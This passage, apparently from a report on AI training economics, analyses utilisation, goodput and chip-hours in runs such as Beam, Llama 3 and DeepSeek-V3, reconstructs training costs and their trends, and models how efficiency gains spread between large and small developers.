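The most detailed recent account is *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American start-up Reflection. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that Reflection trained on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. The run recovered from 103 interruptions, and its goodput was 77%. After a typical failure, the chips took 9.7 minutes to resume training and another 34 minutes to reach 90% of their normal speed. Goodput leaves out this slow recovery, which lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%.

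With a fifth of the training steps left, Reflection relaunched the run with better fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint schedule. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%, so the same chips made 26% more progress per day. NVIDIA got almost the same gain from three months of software work on the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. Reflection's 92% figure covers only 3.4 days, so luck may have helped.

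### Four runs compared

Few developers publish all the figures needed for a comparison. The table adds Apertus-70B, a Swiss public model, with data from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Meta's chip-hours come from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows divide each model's operations by its chip-hours so that the four runs can be compared. A dash means these sources give no figure.

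| | Llama 3 405B (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Apertus-70B (2025) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active / total parameters (billion) | 405 / 405 | 37 / 671 | 70 / 70 | 23 / 501 |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 2,048 H800 | 4,096 H200 | 6,144 GB300 |
| Main number format | BF16 | FP8 | – | BF16 |
| Chip-hours (million) | 30.8 | 2.7 | about 6 | 3.2 |
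| Reported utilisation (BF16 peak) | 38–43% | 39% | – | 18–21% |
| Goodput | over 90% | – | – | 77% |
| Overall speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 342 | 386 | about 290 | 287 |
| Overall share of BF16 peak | 35% | 39% | about 29% | 13% |

Beam's GB300s did less useful arithmetic per hour than Llama's H100s, although their BF16 peak is 2.3 times as high. Even at its steady speed, Beam reached only 472 trillion operations per second per chip. NVIDIA reached 1,648 trillion on the same type of chip in its DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, but it used an 8-bit format and had tuned its software for that model. If Reflection had sustained its best utilisation and final goodput throughout, the run would have taken about a third fewer chip-hours.

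DeepSeek's reported chip-hours leave no time for failures. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training stage, which is exactly 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. The cluster's normal speed gives nearly the same total. DeepSeek reports that unstable training never forced it to return to an earlier copy of the model, but hardware can fail even when training is stable. At Meta's goodput of about 90%, the cluster would have been occupied for 11% longer.

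Other developers disclose less. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* doesn't list its number of training tokens, so readers can't calculate its utilisation from those data. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 reports are more useful on number formats. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) stably in a 4-bit format on up to 25 trillion tokens, far more than in any benchmark run. For the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it measured a loss that averaged less than 0.4% higher than in BF16. That run diverged at one point, but switching to BF16 didn't fix the problem.

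### Why utilisation falls as developers add chips

In Meta's run, each chip did 430 trillion useful operations per second in a cluster of 8,192 chips and 400 trillion in a cluster of 16,384. Doubling the cluster therefore made training 1.86 times as fast.

Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens because batch size affects how well the model learns. Doubling the number of chips therefore halved the work for each group of chips per step, from 32 sequences of text to 16. The chips in each group formed a pipeline of 16 stages. The pipeline's idle time didn't shrink with the work, so idle time took up a larger share of each step.

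A larger cluster is also more likely to contain a slow chip that holds up the rest. Such faults are harder to find than outright failures because everything still appears to work. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Meta saw its training speed vary by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips.

Goodput tends to fall for the same reason. If each network link fails once every five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have a failure about every 26 minutes. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that the average time between failures was 7.9 hours for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The Llama run had 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often, so the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of chips alone.

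### Why mixture-of-experts models are harder to run

The best controlled evidence comes from *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which compares small models trained on H100s. Going from one expert to 32 lowered average utilisation from 35.7% to 22.0%. In matched comparisons, the models with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours.

Much of the work in training depends on a model's total size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer that has 128 experts and sends each token to four of them. Only about 3% of the expert parameters are used for that token, but the chips have to store and update all of them. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its matrix multiplications are smaller and less efficient. If many tokens go to the same expert, the chips that hold the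 others have to wait.

Chips also have to send tokens to experts on other chips. For the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), sending a token to an expert and back moves 1 byte for every 6,144 operations the expert performs. A chip working at 2,000 trillion operations per second, about the FP8 peak of an H800, would therefore need links of about 325 GB/s to avoid being slowed by communication. An H800 can send 200 GB/s to chips in the same server and only 50 GB/s to other servers.

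Overlapping this exchange with arithmetic doesn't always save time. Tao and colleagues found that the two can compete for the chip's resources so much that the arithmetic loses more time than the overlap saves. DeepSeek warns that running arithmetic, memory and links at full load together can push a chip to its power limit.

Developers accept these losses because the design saves many operations. DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as many per token as Llama 3 405B, so it would take far fewer chip-hours even at half the utilisation. Still, the design that learns most per operation may not be the cheapest. In one comparison in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, two models reached nearly the same loss after the same number of operations, but one ran operations about 1.2 times as fast on the same hardware.

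### When a faster chip is cheaper despite lower utilisation

Utilisation often falls on a new chip because memory and interconnect speeds lag behind peak throughput. A training run still gets cheaper if useful speed rises by a larger percentage than the hourly price.

Tao and colleagues measured 858 trillion useful operations per second per chip while training a 1.2-trillion-parameter model in an 8-bit format on up to 512 B300s. Each B300 reached less than a fifth of its 8-bit peak, while Meta's H100s reached 41% of their BF16 peak. But each B300 still performed 2.1 times as many useful operations per second as each H100. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300, which uses the same Blackwell Ultra processor as the B300, costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. If the B300 costs about the same as the GB300, its chip cost per useful operation is roughly a quarter lower than the H100's.

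By the same test, each operation cost more for Beam than for Llama 3, because a GB300 at Beam's steady speed did only 1.2 times as much useful work as one of Meta's H100s. Both comparisons are imperfect because Llama 3 is a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token, while the other two models are mixtures of experts.

### Did DeepSeek's engineering make up for restricted chips?

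DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3 405B or better, yet took one eleventh of the chip-hours. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes this to algorithmic improvements that DeepSeek made despite US export controls. The figures for the main training run allow a rough breakdown:

11.6 ≈ 9.8 (fewer operations per token) × 1.05 (fewer tokens) × 1.13 (more useful work per chip-hour)

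Nearly all of the saving came from needing fewer operations, mainly because DeepSeek chose a mixture-of-experts design. The last factor is small and may not be real, since DeepSeek's hours seem to leave out lost time and Meta's probably include it. While the chips were training, DeepSeek's H800s did slightly less useful work than Meta's H100s, 385 trillion operations per second against 400 trillion.

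That is still impressive for a mixture-of-experts model trained on H800s. An H800 has the same peak BF16 speed as an H100, but NVIDIA cut the speed of its links to other chips in the server from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on those links. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating.

DeepSeek adapted its software and model to the slower links. It avoided splitting individual matrices across chips, which needs the fastest connections. It limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so each token crossed the slow network at most four times, and faster links inside each server then passed it on. A schedule called DualPipe let the chips process one part of a batch while exchanging data for another. The data exchange took up to 20 of each chip's processing units away from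 arithmetic.

DeepSeek's software largely made up for the slow links between its chips, and the model design made the job small enough for the cluster. If the chips had calculated and exchanged data in turn instead of at the same time, the run might have taken twice as long, or about 5.3 million chip-hours. That is still a sixth of Llama's total. FP8 also helped, but DeepSeek didn't repeat the full run in BF16, so the size of the gain is unknown.

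DeepSeek's efficiency didn't make up for having few chips. Zhao and colleagues write that the company's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints limited the cluster to just over 2,000. At DeepSeek's speed, a training run with as many operations as Llama 3 405B's would have taken about 18 months on that cluster. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money.

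The elevenfold figure also compares two models that differ in their data and training methods. Sanderson and colleagues consider an earlier experiment more reliable, in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as a dense model that used the same number of operations per token. DeepSeek's reported total of 2.8 million GPU-hours is credible, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for such a model.

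### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later training stages, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. If those raised the cost by the same proportion as Cottier and colleagues estimate for other developers, the compute for the whole project would have cost between $6.7 million and $22 million.

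The total also includes just 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, the stage that teaches a finished language model to answer questions and follow instructions. DeepSeek kept this stage short partly by using answers from its R1 reasoning models. The total excludes the cost of training those models, as well as salaries and data. A developer without a cluster to rent would have had to buy one. At $30,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, and the cost estimates in Zhao and colleagues' paper imply about $9 million more for the network.

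### Gaps in the public record

The lack of utilisation figures for post-training matters more as that stage grows. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the main training run took. A year earlier, the Chinese developer MiniMax had used only 258,000 H800-hours for reinforcement learning on its M1 model. Reflection gives no utilisation figure for Beam's reinforcement learning. Most of the chips were generating the model's attempts at tasks, so a faster training kernel would have had little effect on them.

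Developers also choose what to publish. They write reports about models they released, so runs that failed or went badly over budget rarely appear. They can report their best speed rather than the average, and count operations in whichever way gives the higher figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for much of the spending on training but publish very little about the hardware efficiency of their leading models.

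No developer has repeated a full run on the same chips with different software, because the second run would cost as much as the first. The closest evidence comes from changes made during a run or short tests alongside it. For example, Reflection found that one kernel used so much of the chip that it delayed data exchanges. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%.

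## What reconstructed training costs show

The cost of training the most compute-intensive AI models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, according to Cottier and colleagues. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. But the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 89% a year. Developers rarely publish what they spend, so outsiders calculate these figures by estimating the size of each run and the price of the hardware behind it.

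### From chip-hours to dollars

Cottier and colleagues began with 276 notable models and kept the 41 that counted as frontier models. They estimated the chip-hours for each run, using the developer's figures for training time, number of chips and utilisation where these existed. They also collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 types of chip.

The chip is only part of the hardware. To include the rest of the server, they multiply the chip's price by 1.64, a ratio they took from the prices of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers. Multiplying by a further 1.23 covers the network between servers. They then write the hardware off, assuming that price-performance improves by 38% a year:

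hardware cost = value at the start of training × 0.322 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The 0.322 is the continuous annual rate of loss, equivalent to a 28% loss over a full year. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table applies the method to the earlier example, a run of 10^25 operations that takes 6.94 million chip-hours on H100s. It assumes the chips came out a year before training began.

| Step | Result |
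|---|---|
| Price of one H100 | $30,000 |
| With its share of the server (× 1.64) | $49,200 |
| With its share of the network (× 1.23) | $60,500 |
| Value after one year (× 0.724) | $43,800 |
| Value lost per hour of training | $1.61 |
| With electricity at 11 cents an hour | $1.72 |
| Cost of 6.94 million chip-hours | $12.0 million |

Buying 10,000 such chips with their servers and network would cost $605 million, and a 29-day run would use up about 2% of that.

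The result depends on how fast the hardware loses value. At the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI now estimates for chips, the same run would cost $13.6 million. H100s have held their value much better than either rate implies, so a calculation based on their actual depreciation would give a lower cost. When rents are high, though, the market rent is a better guide to the cost, because a developer that uses its own chips gives up the rent it could have charged for them.

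As a check, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip-hours by historical cloud prices. This gave costs about twice as high on average, probably because large developers own their chips or negotiate private contracts, but nearly the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year. Because both methods use the same chip-hours, the agreement tests only the prices. If the chip-hours estimated for a run are wrong, both costs will be wrong by the same proportion.

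Google's chips are the hardest to price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the TPU v4 cost $2,203 to manufacture and that an equivalent GPU would sell for $12,119. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, which could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their $30 million estimate for training Gemini Ultra depends on estimates like this one.

The study also estimated the full project cost of four models. For staff costs, it counted the people credited on each model's research paper, assumed a typical contribution of 20% of a full-time job and valued a full-time year at about $330,000, including shares. Staff came to 29–49% of the total, computing hardware to 47–64% and energy to 2–6%. The hardware cost of developing GPT-4, including experiments, was $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. The staff figures are much rougher than the hardware figures. For example, Gemini's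 paper credits 941 people, and the study assumed that 428 of them gave only about 1% of their time. The totals leave out buildings, loan interest and the cost of buying training data.

### How fast frontier cost has grown

The 2.4-fold growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, so the newer 3.5-fold figure lies outside it. The TPU estimates may explain some of the gap. When Cottier and colleagues excluded models trained on TPUs, they estimated that cost grew about 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The newer figure also reflects later years, when developers were spending far more.

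If the cost of the most expensive training run grew 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. At 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $4.7 billion. The largest training run in Epoch AI's estimates, as charted by Our World in Data, is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. That would cost $1.3 billion on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, and should cost less on newer chips. So far, the 2.4-fold rate has been the more accurate forecast.

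The record for training compute has also grown more slowly recently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That means the record has not quite doubled in over a year, while the trend since 2020 is fivefold growth per year. Larger runs may be missing from the data. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

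### Why one cost rises while the other falls

The published trends imply a growth rate for spending on the largest runs:

growth in spending = growth in operations ÷ growth in price-performance = 5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4

This is close to the 3.5-fold growth on Epoch AI's dashboard. The match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth is 4- to 6-fold, and combining the extremes of both intervals gives a range of 2.4- to 4.4-fold.

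The same calculation works less well for the older data. Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year, a dollar must have bought about 80% more operations each year, well above the 38% improvement that Cottier and colleagues assume for chips. Their figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the one-time gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which probably explain much of the difference. The growth rates for compute and spending also cover different periods and sets of models.

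The number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Because no single test can distinguish among weak models and also among strong ones, the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model places each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare models from different years to estimate how much less compute a later model needs to match an earlier one.

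If the operations fall to a sixth and each one costs 1.49 times less, then

cost after one year = 1 ÷ (6 × 1.49) = 0.112 of the original

This is an 89% fall. The next table applies the rates to a run that costs $100 million today, with a slower algorithmic rate for comparison.

| | Frontier run | Same performance, 6-fold algorithmic gain | Same performance, 3-fold algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
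| Today | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| After 1 year | $336 million | $11.2 million | $22.4 million |
| After 2 years | $1.1 billion | $1.3 million | $5.0 million |
| After 3 years | $3.8 billion | $0.14 million | $1.1 million |

It takes logarithms to divide the fall between hardware and algorithms. Better chips alone would cut the cost by 33% and better algorithms alone by 83%, which adds up to more than 100%. Logarithms turn the multiplied factors into a sum, so each one has a definite share:

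hardware's share = ln 1.49 ÷ (ln 1.49 + ln 6) = 0.40 ÷ 2.19 = 18%

Algorithms supply the other 82%.

### How firm the algorithmic rate is

Across the interval for chip price-performance, hardware's share varies only from 15% to 22%. The algorithmic rate is much less certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The lowest and highest rates in this table illustrate such a spread.

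| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly fall in fixed-capability cost | Hardware's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 66% | 37% |
| 3-fold | 78% | 27% |
| 6-fold | 89% | 18% |
| 20-fold | 97% | 12% |

The 3-fold rate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the cost of running models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, the paper looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3-fold a year. A technique can make running a model cheaper without making training cheaper, or the reverse, so this is only a rough check on the sixfold figure.

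Gundlach and colleagues also found that how fast the price falls depends on the level of performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. As in training, the price of a fixed level of performance fell while the price of running frontier models rose, in this case 3- to 18-fold a year.

The ImageNet example is older, but it measures training costs directly. The cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, which is about 3.8-fold, or 73%, a year. That figure includes all sources of savings, so it also suggests a slower decline than 89% a year, though for a much simpler kind of model.

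Progress may have sped up since these estimates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. They found that the loss in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Both larger training runs and better methods can lower the loss, so this speedup doesn't translate directly into a new rate of algorithmic progress. But a rate estimated in 2025 could already be too low.

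### Adding the software that runs on the chip

A compiler speedup doesn't appear in either of these rates, because it changes neither a chip's peak speed nor the number of operations a model needs. It raises utilisation, so the sum needs a third factor:

total saving = price-performance gain × chip-software gain × algorithmic gain

The chip-software gain is the change in utilisation. The table combines three possible changes in utilisation with the 1.49-fold and sixfold gains. NVIDIA achieved the 27% increase in three months on its DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, and the fall from 40% to 34% comes from the earlier example of moving a run from H100s to Rubin.

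| Change in utilisation | Total yearly fall in cost | Hardware | Chip software | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Up by 27% | 91% | 16% | 10% | 74% |
| Down from 40% to 34% | 87% | 20% | −8% | 88% |

Even a large software gain barely changes the percentage fall in cost, because little of the original cost is left to save. The saving still matters to whoever pays for the run. With the 27% gain, a run that cost $100 million a year earlier costs $8.8 million instead of $11.2 million.

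Over several years, the factor has probably been close to 1, because the gains in utilisation that engineers made on older chips tend to be lost on new ones. A developer that bought the new chips without the new software would get less than the 1.49-fold gain.

Both rates also leave out the saving from training in 8 bits instead of 16. In the earlier example, switching an H100 to 8-bit numbers raised its useful operations per second by half, even though utilisation fell. To count that saving, the third factor has to be this speedup, 1.5, rather than the change in utilisation.

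Mixture-of-experts models cause an error in the other direction. All the operations they save are counted as algorithmic progress, but the utilisation they lose is not counted. In the earlier comparison on H100s, utilisation with 32 experts was 62% of that with one. If such a design cut operations to a third, the real saving would be 1.8-fold rather than threefold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes the efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

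On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost $139 million. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At the same hourly price, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger, but most of those released in 2026 still used fewer than 10^26 operations.

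One outside estimator has explained where his numbers went wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and he revised the guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He had inferred the model's size from what Anthropic charges to run it and the profit he thought it made. That required a guess at how efficiently the chips run the model, and he now thinks 40% is more likely than the 60–70% he had assumed. A smaller model would then fit the same prices. He also halved the number of training tokens he assumed for each parameter:

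old estimate: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10^26

new estimate: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10^25

The estimate scales with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models also train on more text. Cutting the parameter count by 31% therefore halves the estimate, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. None of these inputs is public, and a plausible change to two of them changes the estimate by a factor of four. Estimates for models whose developers publish their size and training data, such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, don't have this weakness.

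The disclosure undermines the growth rates less than it undermines the estimates for individual models. If every estimate were three times too high, the growth rate wouldn't change. If instead the estimates were right in 2020 but had drifted to three times the true figure by 2026, training compute would have grown 4.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and spending 2.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold. The models would also have reached their performance with fewer operations than estimated. If the sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress relied on the same inflated figures, the true rate would be about 7.2-fold, and the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability would be falling by 91% a year.

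The frontier series may not need a correction of that size. The seven highest estimates in the data are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so lower figures for Claude wouldn't change them directly. Kaplan also wrote about most Claude models, not all, which Nesov points out leaves room for Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The published rates support this if the sixfold figure for algorithmic progress is right. Fivefold growth in operations and a sixfold gain in what each operation achieves multiply to 30-fold growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 53% of that growth, extra spending for 36%, and better chips for the rest. If the algorithmic rate were threefold instead, spending would contribute slightly more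 than algorithms, at 45% against 41%.

Some apparent gains from better algorithms may come from computing that outsiders haven't counted. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce such gains, but it also takes chip time, which an estimate that covers only pretraining would leave out. The 10^26 figure does include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN cites.

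A developer's compute budget can also be much larger than the cost of its final training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. A run of 10^26 operations, at $139 million, would be about 1.4% of that.

### A national model for Brazil or Mexico

Cost reconstructions can also show who could afford a model that has not been built. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Brazil or Mexico could train a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3. Such a model would not match the frontier but would be good enough for education, legal work, public administration and local languages. The paper compares H100s with the older A100s, for training runs of 90 and 150 days.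 Training would cost $8–14 million on H100s and $19–32 million on A100s, and the study concludes that hardware efficiency determines whether a country can afford the project.

The paper's own spending limit doesn't support that conclusion. Malagon and colleagues set the limit at $52 million, based on a Mexican programme for public internet access. All of their scenarios cost less than that, even though using older chips more than doubles the cost.

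The published costs also don't follow from the study's stated assumptions, which are a 30% addition for servers and other parts and a 16% import duty in Brazil. The costs instead fit a 20% addition and no duty, which is why they are almost identical in the two countries.

More importantly, the comparison uses the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 2,000 trillion operations per second, and the A100's for 16-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion. A developer could really face this choice, because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. But the study assumes that both chips reach 55.2% of their peak speed. For the H100, that is 1,104 trillion useful operations per second, nearly three times the 385 trillion that DeepSeek achieved on chips with the same peak.

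The table shows the recalculated hardware cost for Mexico. The last row uses DeepSeek-V3's actual 3.7 × 10^24 operations instead of the study's assumed 3.0 × 10^24, and applies DeepSeek's utilisation of 39% of the 16-bit peak to both chips.

| Hardware cost in Mexico ($ million) | H100, 90 days | H100, 150 days | A100, 90 days | A100, 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 13.8 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 19.4 |
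| With the stated 30% for other parts | 15.0 | 9.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| Also with 16-bit peaks for both chips | 30.3 | 18.2 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| At DeepSeek-V3's size and utilisation | 52.9 | 31.7 | 61.0 | 36.6 |

When the number format is the same, the H100's cost advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.15. Most of the advantage in the study therefore depends on how well a developer can use 8-bit arithmetic, which requires good software as well as a chip that supports it.

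With DeepSeek's real figures, a 90-day run exceeds the $52 million limit on both chips and a 150-day run stays within it on both, with or without Brazil's import duty. Whether the project is affordable therefore depends on the length of the run, which supports the study's separate argument that governments with few chips should plan for longer training.

These are purchase prices, and the country would still own the chips after the run. Under Cottier and colleagues' write-off method, a 90-day run uses up about 8% of the hardware's initial value, or $4.2 million of the $52.9 million. Renting H100s for DeepSeek-V3's main training stage at the October 2026 neocloud price of $2.74 an hour would cost $7.3 million. A government that could find enough chips to rent would need much less money up front.

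The study leaves out staff and experiments. If experiments bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, a cluster that completes the final run in 90 days would be busy for 108 to 360 days. DeepSeek's utilisation would also be hard for a new team to match.

If algorithms became 3 to 6 times more efficient each year for two years after DeepSeek-V3's release in December 2024, matching its performance would take between a ninth and a thirty-sixth of the operations. The country would then need a cluster costing between $1.5 million and $5.9 million instead of $52.9 million, provided its engineers could learn the methods behind those gains.

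## Theory when every developer gets the same gains

Cheaper training may soon let a country or a small company match DeepSeek-V3 for a few million dollars, but the largest developers can use the same chips and methods to train a better model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that capabilities spread while the biggest investors stay ahead. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect that lead to eventually become very small, even if the leaders' spending grows exponentially. In both papers' basic models, better chips and algorithms reach everyone at the same time.

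### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues write their two-step scheme, from money to operations to performance, as a formula in which i is the investment, f_h is price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as a language model's loss. A capability is the ability to do something in the real world, such as solve a coding problem, and it may appear abruptly as performance improves.

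When f_h or f_a improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. A faster compiler that anyone can download has both effects.

Their example follows three kinds of investor. Each spends a constant amount and can use only the models it trains itself. The table adds invented budgets. Efficiency rises tenfold per period, which takes slightly over a year if algorithms improve sixfold a year and price-performance improves 1.49-fold. Each entry shows how much an investor would have had to spend in period 0 to match what its budget buys in the given period.

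| Investor and budget | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor, $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Smaller company, $10 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Research group, $1 million | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

Suppose capability X takes $1 billion of training at period-0 efficiency. The large investor reaches it in period 1, the company in period 2 and the research group in period 3. But by the time the company has X, the large investor can do ten times as much training as X needs, and may have found a further capability, Y. The large investor stays ahead because each improvement multiplies the amount of training every developer can buy by the same factor.

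The company's wait depends on the two budgets and the pace of progress:

wait in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

At the rates above, an investor with a tenth of another's budget reaches X just over a year later. The wait is 1.5 years if algorithms improve only threefold a year, and 5.8 years if only chips improve. A one-off software gain that made everyone's training 1.3 times as fast would let each investor reach X only about six weeks sooner, and the wait between them would stay the same.

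### Ceilings and winner-takes-all rewards

Leaders lose their advantage if extra performance stops being useful. Suppose that, in the example, training beyond what $10 billion would buy in period 0 doesn't make a model more useful. The large investor reaches that level in period 2, the company in period 3 and the research group in period 4. From period 4 on, all three have equally useful models, although the largest budget is still 100 times the smallest.

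Classifiers for handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters. A product's design can also limit the benefit of better performance. For example, a voice-controlled device with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. But research that Pilz and colleagues cite suggests that most AI applications are still far from any technical limit.

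Developers with equally good models may still not compete on equal terms. The early leader may have tied customers to its other products, as Google has tried to do by building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. It may also have used the profits from its lead to grow and lower its costs. Ownership and use of compute could then stay concentrated even after many developers can afford to train an equally good model.

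In competitive fields, a very small advantage can be enough to win. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take profits they would otherwise have made, and a lawyer only needs a better argument than the other side's. Pilz and colleagues expect leading developers to keep dominating such fields even when their models are only marginally better.

Most AI models have no obvious ceiling but improve less with each extra dollar. Pilz and colleagues note that these diminishing returns could act much like a ceiling if they set in quickly enough. They don't estimate how quickly returns diminish, but Gundlach and colleagues do.

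### The Meek Models calculation

A "meek" model is one that a developer trains on a small, fixed budget. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. It converts compute to loss with a scaling law, an equation that researchers fitted to earlier training runs:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the training run was. Multiplying C by ten removes 30% of the loss above 1.7.

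Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year on the fixed budget and 14-fold for the leader. Subtracting the leader's loss from the other developer's gives

loss gap = 1,070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where t is the time in years and C₀ is the 10^20 operations that $1,000 buys at the start.

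| Year | Leader's budget | Loss on the fixed budget | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |

At first, the leader's extra spending opens a gap. Later, the leader has little loss left to remove, while the other developer is still improving. The gap peaks when its rate of change is zero:

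years to peak = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3

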